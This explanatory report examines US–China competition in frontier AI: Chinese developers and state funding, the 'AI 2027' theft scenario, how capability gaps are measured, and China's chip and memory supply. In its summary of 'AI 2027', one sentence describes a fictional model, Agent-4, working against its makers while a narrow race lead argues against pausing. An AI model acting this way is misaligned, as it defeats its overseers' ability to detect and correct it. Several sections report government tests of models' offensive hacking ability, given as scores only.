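# US–China competition in frontier AI: whether a trailing state can catch up through theft and deployment

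## The two countries, their AI developers and the question

American private companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. Both governments treat the gap as a matter of national power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, partly to preserve its lead, and China is funding its own chip industry. American companies and officials accuse Chinese groups of stealing research or training their models on the outputs of American ones. Analysts disagree about whether a trailing country can catch up this way, and about whether it has to, since it might get more out of a weaker model by using it more widely.

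### From training to use

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes a family of language models called Qwen. A new Qwen model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. During training, Alibaba's computers use the model to predict the next word in a text, compare each prediction with the real word, and adjust the numbers slightly to make later predictions better. After trillions of words, further rounds of training reward the model for following instructions or writing code that works. The final numbers, called the model's weights, fit on a few hard drives.

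Running the finished model is called inference. Someone loads the weights onto chips and sends in a question, and the chips compute an answer a fragment of a word at a time. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone with enough chips can download the weights, alter them and run them. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that, according to Airbnb's chief executive, the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Most of the top American models are closed. Their makers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access.

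Both stages use compute, which is computing power, supplied mostly by specialised AI chips. By a common estimate, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. One chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 600 years for that, so developers connect tens of thousands of chips and run them for months. Training then ends, but inference uses compute for as long as the model has users, and the amount grows with their number.

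Export controls are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or services to certain countries or persons. American rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Customs officers can in principle stop a shipment of chips, but a file of model weights can be copied across a border in minutes, and the owner still has the original. Much of the argument about catching up depends on this difference and on the fact that a stolen file is useless without chips to run it on.

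### Who builds the models

| Developer | Known for | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models, ChatGPT | American AI company |
| Anthropic | Claude | American AI company |
| Google | Gemini | American search and cloud company with its own chip designs |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | American social media company |
| xAI | Grok | Elon Musk's AI company |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Chinese e-commerce and cloud company |
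| ByteDance | Doubao | Chinese company that created TikTok |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Chinese games and messaging company |
| Baidu | Ernie | Chinese search company |
| DeepSeek | V and R model series | Chinese start-up that grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Chinese start-up |
| Z.ai (also Zhipu AI) | GLM | Chinese AI company with listed shares |
| MiniMax | MiniMax models | Chinese AI company with listed shares |
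| Huawei | Ascend AI chips | Chinese electronics company, employee-owned by its own account |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead frontier AI development. The ranking of Chinese developers changes more often. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model, and in the summer of 2026 attention moved to Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model anywhere. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cites an estimate that the best Chinese models now trail the best American ones by about four months. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other industries that have also begun building their own language models: the phone maker Xiaomi, the food-delivery company Meituan and the games studio miHoYo.

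In Washington, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export controls, and another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models, including Chinese ones. The FBI and the intelligence agencies investigate theft, and the Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces. In Beijing, the State Council, China's cabinet, sets the national AI plans. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology turn them into investment and industrial policy, and the Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public. The Ministry of State Security runs civilian espionage, and the People's Liberation Army has its own intelligence and cyber units.

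### What "state-sponsored" covers

Most leading Chinese developers are private companies, so the term "state-sponsored" needs care. At its loosest, it can describe a private firm that gets cheap electricity from a local government and sells software to ministries. State involvement is greater in a firm with a state fund among its shareholders, and greater still in state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom, which build data centres and whose top managers the Communist Party appoints. It is greatest in a national laboratory, where the government pays the researchers and sets the programme. China has publicly funded institutes of this kind, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but they do not make the country's leading models.

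DeepSeek moved along this scale within a year. It took its first outside money in June 2026, in a round of more than $7 billion. As Dina reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026), the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and the top outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The others had to place their capital in a partnership that Liang manages, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). A second round of nearly $16 billion followed in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, but that gives it much less power than the authority to direct the company would, and Liang designed the June deal to keep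 that authority himself.

The Chinese state invests heavily in technology. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, traces how far this money has reshaped the financing of start-ups, and Chan puts the new national venture fund at $138 billion, with robotics as a key target. Less of it reaches the companies that train frontier models than these sums suggest. In September 2026 Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* surveyed 13 Chinese companies and concluded that even a more aggressive state push would probably fund chips rather than the AI labs. The labs have relied mostly on private capital, and have had much less of it than their American rivals. American AI companies raised over $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026, and Chinese start-ups barely a tenth of that, according to Boston Consulting Group figures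 that Yap quotes. Yap runs the Asian business of a financing company and is arguing that these start-ups need more finance, so has reason to stress the gap. Funding is also changing quickly, and DeepSeek's October round alone equals about two-fifths of that Chinese total.

American developers also get help from their government. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists faster permits for power and data centres and executive action to lighten regulation. The two countries differ in how much of the cost the state pays and what it expects in return.

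### Two contests

The United States and China are competing both to have the most capable model and to deploy AI, which means making models available and putting them to work in firms, government and the armed forces. According to JPMorganChase, the US government is betting that a lead at the frontier will become a lasting strategic advantage, while the Chinese government is betting that wide adoption, cheap models that are good enough, and AI built into machines and factories will matter more in the end.

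Chan goes further and argues that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Chan says they want a general-purpose technology that raises output in manufacturing, health care, science and public services, and that this is the purpose of the national "AI Plus" programme. The published record fits this reading reasonably well. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, but later programmes have mostly concerned application, and Rhodium Group's finding about where state money goes also supports this reading.

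China's official priorities are limited evidence of its intentions. A government planning a secret sprint for AGI would not publish the plan. The people running the companies also do not all share those priorities. Liang repeatedly told investors during DeepSeek's fundraising that AGI remained the goal, as Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The stated preference for deployment also partly reflects necessity, because Chinese developers are short of chips and capital, and a country that cannot win the race to AGI soon has every reason to say it prefers to compete on deployment.

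The second contest is also easy to misjudge, because commentators often confuse how widely people use Chinese models with how widely China uses AI. When Airbnb uses Qwen to answer its customers, the model gains a user and Alibaba gains some influence over what developers abroad build on, but no Chinese factory or hospital becomes more productive as a result.

### The story of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a footnoted fictional scenario, is the best-known statement of the catching-up problem. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, leads the world in AI. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leader, who had been more interested in factories than in software, now commits to AI. The government starts merging the country's researchers and computing resources into one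 collective under DeepCent and sends over 80% of new chips to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Even so, the Chinese fall behind on methods, because weaker models give their researchers less help. The intelligence services therefore prepare to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, so they must either take the current model or wait for a better one that OpenBrain may guard more closely. They wait, and in February 2027 they copy Agent-2, a model that has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research into better methods.

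The theft succeeds, but China remains behind. By August DeepCent is running the stolen model and training it further, but at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips. China has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. OpenBrain has already built Agent-3 and is developing Agent-4. American counter-intelligence then catches the last Chinese spy, leaving DeepCent two months behind and forced to train its own models. When OpenBrain's safety researchers later find signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers, the narrow lead over DeepCent becomes the main argument against stopping to investigate.

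By August in the story, AI does most of the research. OpenBrain's methods improve 25 times as fast as human researchers alone could improve them, and DeepCent's improve 10 times as fast, which was OpenBrain's rate in June. At those speeds, the two-month lag represents between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress, so a lag can get shorter in calendar time even as the gap in progress grows.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present all this as their best guess at one possible future, and have since graded their own predictions. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but nearly half of them concern compute, and the graders preferred an average that compute did not dominate. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5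 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that if this estimate is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the story. That is a jump from the earlier grades, but it isn't directly comparable with them, because they averaged over many predictions and the new figure rests on a single quantity at a single company. The estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors. The estimate still changed their minds,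 and they all now think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

These grades measure the speed of AI progress in general. The Chinese part of the story has so far gone differently. In the fictional version, the government began merging the country's AI developers into DeepCent in mid-2026. In reality, during the summer and autumn of 2026, DeepSeek's founder was negotiating to keep control of the company, and a phone maker, a delivery service and a games studio were joining the competition.

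Outside the fictional scenario of *AI 2027*, whether a trailing state can catch up depends on three questions. The first is what holds it back. In *AI 2027* the constraint is chips, and a real government could try to buy, smuggle, rent or make more of them. The second is what it gains from theft. Stolen weights are a finished model that starts to become outdated as soon as it is taken, whereas stolen research methods might remain useful. Training on a rival's outputs may bring part of the benefit without a break-in. The third is when wider use can outweigh a weaker model. This hardly matters in the scenario, where the decisive race is between research programmes and ends within months. The more slowly the frontier moves, the more time a country has to benefit from the models it already has, and the smaller the disadvantage of being second may be.

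## How far behind Chinese models are, and how the gap is measured

On December 8, 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the newest measurement of the gap, based on how well AI models broke into simulated company networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, so by that comparison the Chinese model was four months behind. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap on such work has broadly held since July, when the institute put it at four to seven months.

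The comparison rests on few attempts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each model had ten tries at attacking a small network. Moonshot's Kimi completed the attack three times and Mythos 5 twice. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Nobody was defending the networks. Neither model got into the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, but two OpenAI models have, and the first of them, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September. By the time Moonshot caught up with the American frontier of June, American models had advanced further.

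### Looking backward and looking forward

Those four months are a backward-looking gap, meaning the leader reached the follower's current level four months ago. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the two and notes that most published figures are backward-looking because measuring the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

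If L(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F(t) is the follower's, the backward-looking gap b solves L(t − b) = F(t), and the forward-looking gap f solves F(t + f) = L(t). The leader took b months to go from the follower's current level to its own, and the follower will take f months to make the same gain. If the follower repeats the leader's path at a fixed delay, b and f are equal, even if progress is speeding up. They differ when the leader speeds up and the follower does not. For example, if the leader has gained 3 points a month for the past four months and is now 12 points ahead of a follower that gains 1 point a month, the backward-looking gap is four months and the forward-looking gap is twelve.

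The best-known official figure, a lag of eight months, is backward-looking. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The figure doesn't predict when DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5, the best American model in the same comparison.

For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 estimated both gaps on a scale of general capability. Kimi K3 scored 155.5, between two OpenAI models from February and March, which gives a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 compared it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April, which had an estimated score of 161. At Moonshot's previous rate of 13.8 points a year, gaining the missing 5.5 points would take almost five months, and Mythos Preview was already three months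 old, so the gap is roughly eight months. The fitted trend lines give forward-looking gaps of 8.6 months for Moonshot, 8.8 for Z.ai and 11 for the Chinese frontier as a whole.

Under that forecast, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December. It seems to have done so earlier in hacking, because by October it had a model that matched Mythos 5 in that area, and Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and presumably no weaker. Nobody has shown that Moonshot also caught up early in general capability.

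### From test scores to months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it uses item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of unequal difficulty. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

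On the resulting scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points. That multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks at which DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. CAISI plots each country's record-setting models by release date and fits a line for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines.

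Epoch AI, a research group, uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale on which scaling01 placed Kimi K3. The index uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). Models don't all need to have taken the same benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

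Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a September Mozilla report that gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models. Epoch also measures its gap as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, and at that pace an 8-point gap looks more like seven or eight months than four.

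Each model's score is also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, which American models passed in November 2025. But the error range runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of that error is probably common to all the models, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than the range implies. Even so, a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag means little.

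AISI measures only hacking ability, using two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The other uses the simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack alone. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Chinese models with earlier American ones on both tests and found that the gap, which was six to ten months in 2025, had narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) made a similar comparison for a new Chinese model that month, with separate results for general and cyber capability.

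| Measured by | Chinese model | About level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber only | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
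| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| scaling01, on Epoch's index | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | OpenAI models of February and March 2026 | about 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

### Points and percentages

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where people ask a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead again means odds of 10 to 1. Top ratings were around 1,500 in early 2026, so 2.7% is about 40 points, enough to win about 56% of the votes. The percentage has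 no useful meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% even though the votes were the same. Arena also measures which answers people like, and on everyday questions they may like an older model's answers just as much.

Other percentages have the same weakness. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap as 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the year before. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. Chinese technology writers were gloomier that month. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese models, when American models held almost all the top ten places in several rankings and people were asking whether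 Chinese models were finished.

A gap measured in points can change within weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a popular index that averages ten tests. 佘 reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in late October, Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. By December 4 the model was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), probably because newer American models had come out.

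The widest gap in scores comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

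The institutes also gave Kimi K3 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks from them. It scored 32.2%, while the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The institutes call these results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

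Such scores are compatible with a lag of four to seven months because the American models had only recently pulled ahead. AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Just after such a jump, the leader can be far ahead in points but only a few months ahead in time. In July, AISI declined to predict whether Chinese models could make the same jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in the autumn suggest that Moonshot needed about as long as usual to make it in hacking.

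### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's own report showed V4 roughly level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model one week older, on 19 of them. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 test vision or work as an agent, and none covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents. Kimi K3 came first for building web pages, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind an OpenAI model from the previous December.

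The measured gap also depends on which tests an index includes. scaling01 finds Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with about five months on Epoch's. In July, agent work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers are strong in both. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on that index in October. Yet GPT-6 Astra can break into Zero Energy, which Kimi K3.1 Pro can't do. These results can both be right because the ten tests listed in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* cover areas such as office work, coding, science and factual knowledge, and none is mainly about hacking.

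Chinese models have usually come closest on problems with a short, checkable answer. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, 93% to 92%, but solved 40% of the hacking exercises in Cybench to GPT-5's 74%. AISI likewise found a longer lag for GLM-5.2 on the simulated network than on short tasks. On the network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

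Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, either deliberately or by unknowingly training it on leaked answers. A private test guards against this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test written by CAISI, they scored 42% and 60%. Tuning would explain the wider gap on PortBench, and so would training on the outputs of American models, if that raises scores on familiar tests more than it improves general skill. The gap may also be wider because PortBench is harder.

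One private test points the other way. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of unpublished, realistic office tasks with thousands of files to work through. A model that had merely memorised public tests could not have done that well. Kimi K3 was slow, though, averaging nearly an hour per task, and it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

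### Doubts about CAISI's figures

CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, so its results could be biased in that department's favour. Its first study of DeepSeek, published by its parent agency (NIST, 2025), also counted how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, which does not measure capability. In its defence, CAISI committed to its full set of benchmarks before it had the results, and its estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six after a better Chinese model was released. AISI, which is part of another government, got broadly similar results. It found DeepSeek V4 five months behind on short hacking tasks. On the simulated network, V4 did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

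A more serious objection is that a few tests decide the result. DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within a point on a fifth. Nearly all of its deficit comes from three:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | public |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | private to CAISI |
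| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | semi-private |

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only part of the hacking set and estimated the rest of the score. It also gives each of the five fields equal weight, so the hacking puzzles count for as much as three mathematics tests combined. One defence of this weighting is that the mathematics tests no longer distinguish between models. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scores 90% or more on all three, so only harder tests can reveal a gap. That is a good defence, but it doesn't show that equal weights are right for every user, since the lag is close to zero for someone who wants help with competition mathematics.

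The measured gap also depends on test conditions. On long tasks, both institutes cap the amount of text a model may process, using the same cap for every model. Chinese models are often much cheaper, so a cap in dollars would favour them. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so about 70 DeepSeek runs would cost as much as one Claude run. AISI also says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings, checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, and gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai without which its mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower. An equal text cap is reasonable for judging whose model is more capable, but a dollar comparison is better for judging what a company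 or an attacker can do with a given budget.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

Nearly all these figures measure the time between public announcements, but the leading companies use their models before announcing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back stronger models in July, partly because of legal uncertainty over what those models could do in hacking and weapons research. scaling01 also suspects that more thorough safety testing adds perhaps another month to the American delay. The true gap between the laboratories is therefore probably wider than the measured one, but how much wider is a guess, because Chinese developers have unreleased models too and outsiders know even less about those.

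*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the measured gap to grow as American restrictions tighten, to as much as nine months.

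## Computing power and what state backing adds to it

Chinese developers have repeatedly named limited access to compute as a core reason they struggle at the frontier, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. It is hard to establish how much compute they have, because smuggled chip sales go unreported and none of the four big American cloud companies would tell the newsletter ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

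### Counting the chips

Analysts add up estimates from company filings, tender documents and reports of smuggling. To compare chips of different strength they use the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts four sources of Chinese compute:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
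|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

One ChinaTalk writer estimates that China has the use of about 2.8 million chips, roughly 14% of the world total of about 20 million. A second, working separately, estimated how many chips China's AI workloads need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Both writers had to guess at large parts of the calculation, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk says its figure is reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

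More than a third of the total is rented abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. Without it, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, apparently also without rented chips. An official Chinese speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, puts the total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 delivers about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. The estimates for chips inside China therefore agree fairly well, and most of the doubt is about smuggling and renting.

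The United States has perhaps five to seven times as much AI computing power as China. Rhodium Group cites an April 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that gave the United States 75% of world AI compute and China 15%. Aberdeen Investments' *Who’s winning the AI race?* gives American firms 70% and Chinese firms 10%. The gap is much narrower in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. It quotes a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who puts the United States at 46% and China at 21%, but that count appears to cover all computing, including ordinary servers that are of little use for training a frontier model.

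Individual American companies have computing power on the scale of all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, nearly twice what all Chinese companies own or rent. OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

H100-equivalents also understate China's capacity for inference (running models for users), because the unit is a better guide to training. Before April 2025 Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with weak arithmetic performance but very fast memory. Together they count as only 224,000 H100s, yet ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference.

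### What Chinese factories can make

These figures describe existing chips, and Chinese factories supply a much smaller share of new ones. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Each Ascend is also far less powerful. The newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, while Nvidia's current B300 does nearly seven times as much as the 950. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch's error range.

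Both totals leave out other companies' chips. Huawei accounts for a little over three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller companies make the rest. In the US, Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and Google's alone come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents.

China has trouble making both main parts of an AI chip. The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply it with data.

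SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's logic dies. Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML has made machines that use it, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead and has to expose the same layer several times, which is slower, costs more and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines before 2030 and expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density until then.

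SMIC can still make many second-rate dies. In 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's comparable capacity is more than 11 times that of Huawei and SMIC, but TSMC's lines also make chips for the world's phones and computers. Memory supply currently limits Huawei more than die production does.

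Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 85% of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes the rest. Chinese firms stockpiled some 13 million stacks of it before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Its estimate of this year's Ascend production shows how much Huawei has had to improvise:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
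|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, or HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, an advanced type, and plans a large expansion in 2027, according to press reports summarised by the market research firm TrendForce. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, though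 a design still has to be developed into something a factory can make cheaply.

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. More memory alone would not close the gap, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. In a very favourable case for 2030, China would make 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is about a seventh of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

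Huawei has two ways to get more from weak chips. The first is to wire more of them together. Its current system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its next is due to join 8,192. Data travels less evenly across so large a system, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well it works. The second is to stack one logic die on top of another, which Huawei plans to do in Ascend chips from 2030. Nvidia will probably stack denser dies two years earlier. Huawei sometimes beats its timetable. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, another Global Times article, that the next Ascend will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But an earlier launch does little for total output while memory is in short supply.

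### Electricity and capital

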